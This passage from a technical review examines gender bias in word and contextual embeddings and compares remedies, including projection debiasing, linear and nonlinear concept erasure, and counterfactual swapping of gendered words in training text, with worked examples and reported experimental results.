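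The speaker's voice explains much of this. Conti and colleagues found that the model relied heavily on the sound of "I" and other words speakers use for themselves. When they removed the information from the audio, the model's average preference for masculine forms was between 74% and 81%, depending on the language, which is stronger than the preference in its training text. A second type of model had a preference of 63% or 64% without the audio, slightly weaker than in its training text, so models don't always amplify the preference in their text.

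Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general preference for the masculine rather than a separate gender for each word. This counts against the simplest version of the text explanation, in which a model reproduces the ratio for every word. The text could still be the source of the bias, since the general preference also matches it. Many of the words, such as "become" and "grew", have no obvious gender stereotype, so the results may not apply to words like "nurse" and "engineer".

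### Embeddings used in search

Search tools often use contextual models that turn a whole document into one vector. These vectors can contain a lot of information about gender. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes using OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-3-large on the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts of applicants for admission. The researchers left out the fields that stated gender. Given a random woman and a random man, a simple model could still tell from the vectors which was which 99.6% of the time.

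This high accuracy is not in itself evidence of a stereotype, because letters of recommendation normally contain "he" or "she" and a vector that summarises a letter will reflect that. However, a program trained on biased decisions can use this gender information to repeat them.

*What is in a name?* (2025) reports that the vectors embedding models produce for stories tend to depend more on the characters' names than on the plot. A search for similar stories could therefore rank a story with the same names but a different plot above one with the same plot but different names.

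Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, tested five open models with 118 search queries on topics where gender should not affect the ranking. Each query came with documents in otherwise identical male, female and neutral versions. The researchers replaced parts of a model's internal calculations for one version with those for another to find out which parts changed the score.

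The differences began in the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a contextual model starts from before it processes the sentence. This was predictable because the documents differed only in their gendered words. Less predictably, in most of the models the differences then passed through a few components in the last layers that also detect whether a document repeats words from the query.

Some differences between the versions may therefore have little to do with gender. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document that uses "partner" has an advantage over one that uses "boyfriend" or "girlfriend" because it repeats a word from the query. The researchers traced the differences through the models but not back to the training text, so they could not tell how much of the remaining gender effect comes from that text.

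## What does correcting the vectors achieve?

A programmer who wants less biased vectors can change the finished vectors instead of the training text. This requires neither the corpus nor any retraining, so it is possible even for the Google News vectors, whose corpus is not public.

### Subtracting the gender direction

Projection debiasing, the method Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016, has three steps:

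1. Choose pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", and find the gender direction, $g$, from the differences between their vectors.
2. For each word that ought to be neutral, measure how far its vector extends along the gender direction, and subtract that part.
3. Leave alone the words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".

If $g$ has a length of 1, the second step is

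$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, with "she" at (0.7, 0.1), "he" at (−0.1, 0.7) and "nurse" at (0.4, 0.2). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (0.8, −0.6), which already has a length of 1, so this is the gender direction. The dot product of "nurse" with it is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 times the gender direction moves "nurse" to (0.24, 0.32):

| | Dot product with "she" | Dot product with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" |
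|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| "nurse" after | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues added a step called equalising, which moves pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differ only along the gender direction. A neutral word like "babysit" is then equally close to both. But equalising also removes legitimate differences, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" lacks.

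### The evidence from 2016

To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" from the Google News vectors, and asked ten crowdworkers to judge each one. The share of analogies that at least half of the crowdworkers considered stereotyped fell from 19% before the correction to 6% after it. The number of appropriate analogies, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same. The vectors' general quality also stayed about the same. Scores on two tests of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on a standard set of analogies stayed at 57.0.

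The fall in stereotyped analogies is less impressive than it looks, because the test measures what the method removes. The program searches for pairs of words whose difference points the same way as the difference between "she" and "he". After the correction, the difference between any two neutral words is at right angles to that direction, so the pair scores zero. Any stereotyped analogy that remains must include a word that the method did not correct.

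A harder test is whether the correction also weakens what Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias, the links between two neutral words that lean toward the same gender. Before the correction, the occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football" included "receptionist" and "waitress". Afterwards, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced them, although "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five. This is encouraging, but it is one example, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no good way to measure indirect bias.

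### Which words should keep their gender?

Someone also has to decide which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 such words from a vocabulary of about 26,000, and called the choice partly subjective. "Nursing", for example, is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding. They then trained a classifier on this list to find more such words in the full vocabulary of three million, which brought the total to 6,449.

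The longer list contains obvious mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it spares "wolf cub" and "au lait" but not "godfather". They suggest a rule that needs no such list. It compares a word's position along two directions, one from pairs that define gender, such as "man" and "woman", and one from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife". If the word extends further along the stereotyped direction, the rule corrects it, and otherwise it spares it. They counted how many of the stronger analogies survived with each approach:

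| Method of choosing words to spare | Appropriate analogies kept | Biased analogies kept |
|---|---|---|
| List of 6,449 words | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Comparison of two directions | 94.9% | 36.7% |

Both rows use the same subtraction, so the difference between them comes entirely from the choice of words. The first row looks much worse than the 2016 results, partly because the measures differ. The 2016 test counted stereotyped analogies in a newly generated list, while this one counts how many of the original analogies survive. Ethayarajh and colleagues also used Wikipedia vectors, whereas the list was made for Google News. Their own rule may have an advantage because they built it from stereotyped analogies and tested it on them too.

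### Does the bias survive?

The best-known objection to projection debiasing is that it hides bias without removing it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the corrected Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one number of each vector, which users can then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and ranked the rest by how strongly they leaned male or female before the correction. In the first experiment, they used a standard clustering algorithm, given no gender information, to sort the corrected vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. In the third, they counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned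 male and correlated this count with the profession's original lean.

| | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, before | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses original lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between professions' lean and neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Random guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEATs with men's and women's names, and all three associations were still statistically significant in both sets of corrected vectors.

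Much of the bias remains because subtracting the gender direction barely changes the similarity between typical occupations. For two vectors of length 1, the subtraction changes their dot product by the product of their two gender components. The average component for occupations in the Google News vectors was 0.08, so the similarity between two typical occupations that lean toward the same gender falls by only about 0.006. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

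Some of what the classifier finds may not be bias. The female words in the experiment included "breastfeeding", "bra" and "sew", and the male ones included "rookie", "teammate" and "training camp". A classifier could separate many of these by topic, and a useful embedding has to keep topics apart. But the separation could still do harm. Gonen and Goldberg worry about a program that learns from past hiring decisions to prefer CVs containing words typical of men. The program wouldn't need words like "he" to do this, and the corrected vectors would still help it generalise from one typically male word to another.

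### When projection equals a change in the text

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, projection debiasing is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. They call a corpus unbiased for a pair such as "she" and "he" if every other word is equally associated with both in the table that training compresses. For word2vec, this means "nurse", for example, has the same PMI with "she" as with "he".

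The proof is short. It makes the same two assumptions as the earlier calculation of a word's position between "he" and "she": perfect compression, and context vectors that are the word vectors multiplied by $\lambda$. The difference between the two cells for a corrected word $w'$ is then

$$w'\cdot c_{\text{she}}-w'\cdot c_{\text{he}}=\lambda\,w'\cdot(v_{\text{she}}-v_{\text{he}})=0$$

The last step holds because the correction makes $w'$ perpendicular to the difference between the pronoun vectors. The two cells are therefore equal, just as the two dot products for "nurse" in the example both became 0.20. In this ideal case, correcting the text has the same effect as correcting the vectors. However, the theorem does not show how to write such a text, or whether natural sentences could produce exactly that table.

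The 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues doesn't meet two of the theorem's conditions. First, it scales all vectors to a length of 1 before the correction. If the vectors for "he" and "she" have different lengths, scaling them changes the direction of the line between them, and the method subtracts the wrong part. Second, it removes only the main direction, but the theorem requires removing every direction that the chosen pairs span, which can be as many as ten for ten pairs.

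Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. A word that is equally associated with "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policewoman" than with "policeman" if those two words differ in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender.

Adding more pairs would not fully answer the objection, because the theorem's definition of an unbiased corpus covers only associations with gendered words. A writer could use "nurse" and "receptionist" equally often with "he" and "she", and still use both near "caregiver". Perfect vectors trained on that text would keep them close together. The surviving clusters therefore reflect a limit of this definition of bias, and do not show that correcting the text to the same standard would work better than correcting the vectors.

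Real vectors have too few dimensions to compress the counts perfectly, so the two remedies can give different results. Balancing the direct counts for "nurse" would leave its indirect association with "she" through words like "midwife". Projection removes the lean along the chosen line, whether from direct or indirect association, but the rest of the vector still reflects the original text.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

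Later methods search the vectors for gendered directions instead of relying on hand-picked pairs. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones. A linear classifier adds up a vector's numbers with fixed weights. They removed the direction the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times.

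Before the correction, a linear classifier could sort the GloVe words by gender perfectly. Afterwards its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy from 100% to 54.4%. Removing the differences between ten hand-picked pairs lowered it only to 80.7%, so a lot of gender information remains outside those pairs.

The accuracy of the kind of classifier Gonen and Goldberg used also fell to chance, and the clusters no longer matched gender. But a small neural network was still right 85.0% of the time, and the correlation between professions and their neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues note that some of this correlation may not be bias. Many neighbours of "chemist" used to lean male, but they may be its neighbours because they are also scientific words.

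In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between the average male and average female vectors gave similar protection to removing 35 directions and disturbed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages are enough. It proves that a linear classifier trained in the usual way can learn nothing about gender if, and only if, the average vector is the same for both groups. It also gives a formula for the smallest change that makes the averages equal. Applying the formula to BERT's vectors for short biographies reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at guessing the subject's gender to chance, while accuracy at guessing the subject's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

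He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds for the data used to calculate the change, but not necessarily for new data. It also covers only linear classifiers. For example, if one number in each vector is −1 for half the male words, 1 for the other half, and 0 for all female words, both averages are 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from this number. But a program that checks whether the number is zero can sort every word correctly.

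### Can any method stop every classifier?

A correction that hides gender from one nonlinear classifier often fails to hide it from another. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) corrected GloVe vectors in seven ways, most of them designed to work against a particular kind of nonlinear classifier. A correction usually worked fairly well against the classifier it was designed for, whose average accuracy was then between 49% and 75%. But a neural network with one hidden layer still identified gender 97% of the time after every correction.

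*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain gender in a form as hard to find as an encrypted message. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method with a full guarantee, but the method requires knowing the distribution of the vectors, which is hard to estimate from little data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still calls the general task "largely an open problem".

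Two methods from 2026 come closer in practice. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and gender. On the BERT biographies, their method lowered the accuracy of several nonlinear classifiers at predicting gender to about chance, while the best earlier method had left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher. This is strong evidence that the method works against the classifiers they tried, but it doesn't prove that it works against all others.

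Removing gender from the vectors can make them much less useful for other tasks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares methods at the point where classifiers guessed gender from BERT's vectors for biographies about 56% of the time, which is roughly chance for this data. Accuracy at guessing the profession was then between 56% and 61% with Obliviator and about 74% with the paper's own method.

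Simai and colleagues train one network to produce a new vector without gender, and another to rebuild the original from the new vector plus the person's gender. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the new vector is statistically independent of gender, no classifier can recover gender, and the new vector keeps as much other information as possible. They do not guarantee that training will meet these two conditions. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping. They call this assumption idealised, and it is clearly false for professions, since most nurses are women.

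### When gender and meaning overlap

He and colleagues proved that this overlap forces a choice, even if the only concern is linear classifiers. Suppose that 20% of the women and 5% of the men in a set of biographies are nurses. Take any linear score that averages $m_1$ for nurses and $m_0$ for everyone else, with no difference between women and men in the same group. The gap between the average scores of women and men is then

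$$(0.20-0.05)(m_1-m_0)$$

To hide gender across the whole set, this gap has to be zero. There are only two ways to close it. One is to make $m_1$ equal $m_0$, but then the score can no longer pick out nurses. The other is to let the scores of women and men in the same group differ, which reveals gender within the group. So no correction can hide gender both overall and within each profession and still let a linear classifier recognise the profession.

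He and colleagues tested this on images, not text. After the LEACE correction, the attribute they wanted to hide was still detectable within groups in all four models they tried on photographs of faces. The proof does not depend on the kind of data, so it should also apply to Gonen and Goldberg's clusters. If words about sport mostly lean male, a correction that hides the lean across the whole vocabulary must either make sport words harder to tell from words on other topics or leave a gender difference among words on the same topic.

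## What does correcting the text achieve, and is it the better remedy?

If biased text produces biased vectors, a developer can change the text and train again. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions this is equivalent to correcting the vectors. Real vectors don't meet those conditions, and in experiments each remedy does better on some tests.

### Swapping the gendered words

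*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). A program copies every sentence in the corpus, swaps the gendered words in the copy using a list of word pairs, and adds the copy to the corpus. For example, if the corpus contains "The woman cleaned the kitchen", the program adds "The man cleaned the kitchen".

Suppose that "he" appears near "engineer" 900 times and "she" 150 times. The swapped copy reverses these counts, so the combined corpus has 1,050 of each. The same happens for every neutral word, and the pronouns become equally common overall. In theory, CDA removes both the frequency imbalance and the association with "he" or "she". It does not change how often neutral words occur near each other, so "nurse" appears near "receptionist" as often as before.

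The English pronoun "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him", because the first "her" is possessive and the second is an object. A list of word pairs cannot distinguish the two uses, so Lu and colleagues use labels that give each word's part of speech.

A grammatical swap can still make a true statement false. If a passage calls Elizabeth "she" and "queen", the swapped copy would call her "he" and "king". Lu and colleagues therefore don't swap gendered words that refer to someone named in the text, which leaves most of the pronouns in a biography unchanged.

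Leaving pronouns that refer to named people unswapped can even strengthen a bias. Imagine a corpus with 2,000 "he"s, half of which refer to named men, and 600 "she"s, a third of which refer to named women. "Executive" occurs near 100 of the "he"s and five of the "she"s, all of which refer to named people, so a "he" is six times as likely as a "she" to have "executive" nearby. Adding a copy of the corpus in which only the other pronouns are swapped gives 3,400 "he"s, 200 of them near "executive", and 1,800 "she"s, ten of them near it. A "he" is then 10.6 times as likely as a "she" to have "executive" nearby.

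Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, solve this by swapping first names too. They paired the 2,500 most common American names of each gender, matching them by how common they are and how specific they are to one gender. Pairing "James" with "Sybil" would make a rare name very common, and pairing "John" with "Taylor" would often replace a man's name with one that men also use.

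They also proposed counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which swaps the words in a randomly chosen half of the documents instead of adding a copy. "Engineer" would then have about 525 neighbours of each gender. The corpus stays the same size and avoids the odd statistics of duplicated text, in which nearly every word occurs an even number of times. The program swaps the words throughout each chosen document, so a person's gender stays consistent within it.

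Swapping names keeps the grammar consistent but can make sentences false. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a president's treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, becomes "Cynthia Geithner". The program also changed "this guy" to "this feminine". False sentences may do little harm in a corpus for static embeddings, which only need to position words relative to one another. They matter more for a language model that people will ask factual questions.

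### Deleting, reweighting and adding documents

A developer can also delete the text that contributes most to a bias. Brunet and colleagues reversed a WEAT result by removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, but the most influential article was an accurate obituary of an astronomer. A more targeted version would weaken a stereotype by deleting single sentences, removing some like "She was a talented housekeeper" and keeping those like "He was a talented housekeeper".

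McGovern's reweighting method multiplies an article's co-occurrence counts by its estimated contribution to the bias, and subtracts the result from the table for the whole corpus:

$$X'=X-\beta^{(k)}X^{(k)}$$

Here $\beta^{(k)}$ is article $k$'s contribution to the WEAT effect size. An article that contributes 0.004 loses 0.4% of its weight, while one that reduces the bias has a negative $\beta^{(k)}$, so it gains weight. On Simple English Wikipedia, the effect size for science and arts fell from 0.577 to 0.461, while accuracy on analogies stayed at about 35%. This improvement is modest, and the method updates only the vectors of the words in the test. A developer would have to repeat it for each kind of bias.

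Writing the missing articles is the only one of these remedies that adds true information, but it is also the slowest. According to Women in Red's June 2026 count, English Wikipedia would need about 1.27 million more biographies of women to match the number about everyone else. Even then, the associations would hardly change if the new articles resembled the existing ones.

### Swapping compared with projection

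Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the remedies directly. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large collection of news text, and applied several versions of swapping and projection. These are some of the WEAT effect sizes, where positive values link mathematics or science with men:

| | Gigaword, mathematics | Gigaword, science | Wikipedia, mathematics | Wikipedia, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
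| No correction | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDS with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Projection | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Projection with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

On this measure, projection did slightly better overall. Plain CDA hardly changed the Wikipedia results, and swapping names as well still left a large effect for science, though in theory it should have left none. Gendered words missing from the list and names outside the 2,500 pairs could explain some of what remains, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not test this.

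Swapping preserved legitimate knowledge about gender better than projection did. The researchers tested the vectors on 506 family analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". Uncorrected vectors got 9.3% wrong on Gigaword and 8.7% wrong on Wikipedia. The best version of projection raised the error rates to 27.1% and 18.8%, while the swapping methods lowered them slightly. The researchers report an average advantage of 19% for swapping over projection. This figure measures how well the vectors complete appropriate analogies, not how well they avoid stereotyped ones.

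Projection's errors may come partly from its list of words to leave unchanged. If "niece" is missing from the list, projection removes its gender, and an analogy that relies on that gender fails. The list had 2,141 words for Gigaword and 7,146 for Wikipedia, and the error rate was higher for Gigaword. Two corpora are too few to establish that the list contributes to the errors, but Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that the choice of words matters a great deal.

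The researchers also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering experiment with the 1,000 most gendered words. Only swapping with names made much difference. CDS with names reduced the purity of the clusters by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. Adding the same names to projection reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the longer list of gendered words cannot fully explain the larger reduction from CDS.

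Those percentages exaggerate how well swapping mixed the words. They refer to the V-measure, which is 1 if the clusters match the words' original gender perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. For two groups of equal size, where a share $p$ of each falls into the matching cluster, the V-measure is

$$V=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

CDS with names scored 0.420 on Gigaword and 0.609 on Wikipedia. If the errors were evenly divided, these scores mean that about 86% and 92% of the words still fell into the matching cluster. A classifier could still identify the original gender of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words. CDS with names hides gender better than projection in this comparison, but most of the structure remains. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that some of this structure, such as a link between "engineer" and "car", need not be a stereotype.

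Neither remedy harmed the vectors' general quality much. On Gigaword, their correlation with people's judgements of word similarity was 0.385 without correction, 0.380 after CDS with names, and 0.395 after projection.

### Correcting the text an application learns from

An application built on embeddings usually has its own training text. A coreference system, for example, which works out which words refer to the same person, learns from documents in which people have marked the answers. Developers can swap the gendered words in these documents without changing the embeddings.

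Lu and colleagues tried this with two coreference systems. One used fixed vectors, and the other adjusted its vectors during training. The researchers measured bias as the average difference between the scores for "he" and "she" in sentences like "The doctor ran because he was late". They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines how many of a system's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds:

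| | Fixed vectors, bias | Fixed vectors, F1 | Adjusted vectors, bias | Adjusted vectors, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.00 | 67.2 | 2.95 | 69.1 |
| Projection before training | 2.03 | 67.1 | 2.50 | 68.8 |
| Projection after training | not possible | not possible | 0.90 | 66.0 |
| CDA | 1.03 | 67.4 | 0.93 | 69.0 |
| CDA and projection before training | 0.51 | 67.1 | 0.72 | 68.5 |

CDA removed about two-thirds of the bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Projection before training removed much less, especially for the system that adjusted its vectors. Lu and colleagues conclude that this system relearned the bias from its own training text. Projection after training removed more, but it lowered accuracy because the rest of the system had adapted to the original vectors. Combining CDA with projection worked well if the projection was done before training. When it was done afterwards,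 the second system overcorrected and favoured women.

Zhao and colleagues found an even larger effect in a coreference system that used ELMo. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". In half of the sentences the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job, and in the other half it does not. These are the results for sentences in which grammar gives no clue to the answer:

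| F1 score | Fits the stereotype | Contradicts it | Gap | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training text | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 | 72.7 |
| With swapped copies added | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 | 71.0 |

The gap almost disappeared, partly because the system got worse at the stereotyped sentences. We would expect this if the system had been using the stereotype as a clue and stopped. Its average over both halves rose from 64.3 to 65.4, but its score on ordinary text fell by 1.7 points.

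Zhao and colleagues corrected the coreference system's training text but left the news corpus behind ELMo unchanged. ELMo's vectors were as biased as before, but the coreference system learned to rely less on that bias. This is strong evidence for correcting an application's own training text, but it does not show what correcting the corpus that produced the embeddings would achieve.

They also tried a correction that needs no retraining. For each test sentence, they computed ELMo's vectors for the original and for a swapped version, and gave the system the average. The gap was still 14.3 points, or 11.1 in a second version of the method. Averaging worked much better when the sentence's grammar also indicated the answer.

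### Do less biased vectors make less biased applications?

Much of the work on correcting embeddings assumes that less biased vectors will make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption by making vectors both more and less biased than normal, either by deleting up to 5% of the training text or by adjusting the vectors after training. They then used these vectors to build coreference systems in English and hate speech detectors in English and Spanish.

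WEAT scores did not reliably predict bias in the applications. For coreference, the scores were moderately correlated with bias in word2vec but not in fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT scores rose with the gender gap in the share of hateful tweets detected when the researchers moved the vectors, but the two measures went in opposite directions when the researchers changed the text. They advise developers to test applications directly.

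The WEAT lists and the applications often concerned different stereotypes, however. A test about mathematics and arts may say little about whether a system thinks that doctors are men. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with word lists drawn from the applications' own test data. They made 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. These are the ranges of the rank correlations between WEAT and gender bias in the applications:

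| | Matched word lists | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Correcting the right words in the embeddings can make a coreference system fairer. But vectors with a WEAT score of zero still left a gap of about 0.1 in the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1), so a developer who relied on WEAT would underestimate the bias. Hate speech detection is different, perhaps because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

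The choice of test data matters for contextual embeddings too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), which considered only gender bias, reports that a strong correlation between a model's internal bias and its behaviour in applications disappeared ($r^2$ = 0.025) when the two were measured on different datasets. A more recent review of such studies, in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), also warns that an internal bias score can change while behaviour stays the same.

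*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studied RoBERTa, a contextual model similar to BERT. The researchers altered the pretrained model in several ways, then trained it further to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography had originally used "he". This ratio stayed about the same however strongly the researchers applied a form of projection before the further training.

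They never changed RoBERTa's pretraining corpus, but they did compare the pretrained model with a version that had no pretraining and started from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). The biographies alone were enough to produce this pattern, so correcting the pretraining text would probably not have helped much here.

Steed and colleagues equalised the number of women and men in each occupation in the biographies, but the pattern of bias hardly changed. They point out that equalising the numbers does not change how the biographies describe women. Swapping gendered words could change some of those descriptions, but they did not try it.

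Pretraining mattered more when RoBERTa was trained to detect toxic comments. The pretrained model still treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity after every comment containing the word was removed from the further training data. A version without pretraining lost the bias. A developer may therefore need to correct both the pretraining text and the text used for further training.

A different kind of upstream correction may carry over better. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a model on one task with a penalty for bias can make it less biased on a second task, even when the second round of training has no such penalty. Steed and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, since in both cases further training can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

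### Swapping in language models

Lu and colleagues also applied CDA to the whole training corpus of a small language model, so this experiment does test correcting the training text. The corpus was only 36,718 sentences long, all from Wikipedia. Swapping every gendered word reduced the model's bias by 85%, while leaving words that referred to named people unchanged reduced it by 46%. Both versions predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original model. Projection after training reduced the bias by 72% but made the model's predictions much worse.

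Retraining a large model from scratch is much more expensive, so Hossain and colleagues continued training BERT and similar models on a small set of swapped news sentences. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences like "___ dreams of being a full-time engineer". For each occupation, they averaged the base-2 logarithm of the ratio over 51 sentences and took the absolute value. They then averaged the results over 60 occupations.

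The score for BERT's basic version fell from 1.27, where one pronoun is typically 2.4 times as probable as the other, to 0.08, where it is 1.06 times as probable. This took fewer than 7,000 sentences, and the researchers report that the models still performed well on other tasks.

The test favours the method, though, because the researchers selected training sentences containing the same 60 occupations as the test. They did not show that the correction extends to other jobs. The score also does not distinguish gender associations with particular jobs from an overall imbalance in pronoun frequency. If a model preferred "he" by the same factor for every job, the score would be high even without any difference between nurses and engineers, and training on equal numbers of each pronoun could remove that preference.

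Continued training may also leave older associations in place. Later tuning made women more common in the OLMo models' stories but left much of the stereotyped order of occupations intact. A model that seems neutral in Hossain and colleagues' sentences could still behave differently in longer text.

### What the swap lists miss

A program that swaps gendered words depends on its word list. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) ran the method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues on a woman's biography, and it turned her bachelor's and master's degrees into "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It changed another woman into a man but left the phrase "teaching herself some Python", because the list lacked "herself".

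Some pairs introduce new stereotypes. Lu and colleagues' list matches "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that the second pair treats "manager" as a male word, although people now use it for both genders. Other words, such as "uterus" and "breastfeed", have no counterpart. If the program leaves them unchanged, it can produce sentences like "he gave birth", an example from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019).

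Tokpo and Calders trained a language model to write the swapped sentences instead. The model can change gendered words that are missing from the list and avoid words that don't fit the context. On biographies, its output was hardly more fluent than the output of the list with names. On online comments, its output was more fluent than the originals, which suggests that the model also changed wording that had nothing to do with gender.

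Swapping words from a list is not enough in languages with grammatical gender. To make the Spanish phrase "el enfermero cansado" (the tired male nurse) refer to a woman, the article and adjective must change along with the noun, giving "la enfermera cansada". Programs can do this by analysing how the words in a sentence depend on each other, but each step adds errors.

Such languages also make the result harder to check. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that most of the nouns in an existing Spanish translation of WEAT were grammatically feminine, both for science ("ciencia", "geometría") and for the arts ("escultura", "novela"). They had to rebuild the lists with balanced grammatical gender before using the test.

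Swapping also assumes there are two genders. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers and found that most treated gender this way and studied only English or a few other widely used languages. A program that swaps "he" and "she" does nothing for people the text calls "they". Adding a third version of each sentence with "they" would be hard to automate, because "they" is also a plural and takes a different verb form.

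Another drawback of correcting the text is that the embeddings must be trained again. Sun and colleagues note that CDA doubles the training text, which can greatly increase training time. CDS avoids the doubling but, unlike projection, still requires the corpus and a complete training run.

### What would a fair corpus look like?

Researchers have used at least three definitions of success for these experiments. Under the first, a corpus mentions women and men equally often. Under the second, it links women and men with jobs and traits at real-world rates. Under the third, gender makes no difference to the surrounding words, so swapping "he" and "she" throughout would leave the statistics unchanged. Lu and colleagues use a version of the third when they compare a model's scores for sentences that differ only in gender.

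Imagine a town with 100 working women and 100 working men, and a newspaper that mentions each of them once:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 80 | 20 |
| Engineers | 20 | 80 |

The newspaper mentions equal numbers of women and men, and it matches the town exactly. But "nurse" is four times as common near female words as near male ones, so gender affects the context. After CDA, half of the nurses and half of the engineers in the text are women. This removes the effect of gender on context, but the text no longer matches the town. Whenever women and men are unevenly distributed across jobs, no corpus can both match that distribution and keep context independent of gender.

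Equal numbers of mentions of men and women are the easiest correction to check, but they give the weakest guarantee that the vectors will be unbiased. Vectors trained on the balanced GAP collection still linked men with careers and women with families. Equal numbers would mainly help with distortions caused by "he" being much more common than "she".

Matching the corpus to the world also requires judgment, because someone has to choose the country and the year and correct for reporting bias. A corpus that matched today's workforce would also preserve today's inequalities, so a program that screens CVs could learn to repeat them.

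Removing every effect of gender has the opposite problem, because it also removes facts. "Pregnant" would become as strongly associated with "he" as with "she". If the original text says that women earn less than men, the swapped copy says that men earn less than women, so the combined corpus no longer shows which group earns less.

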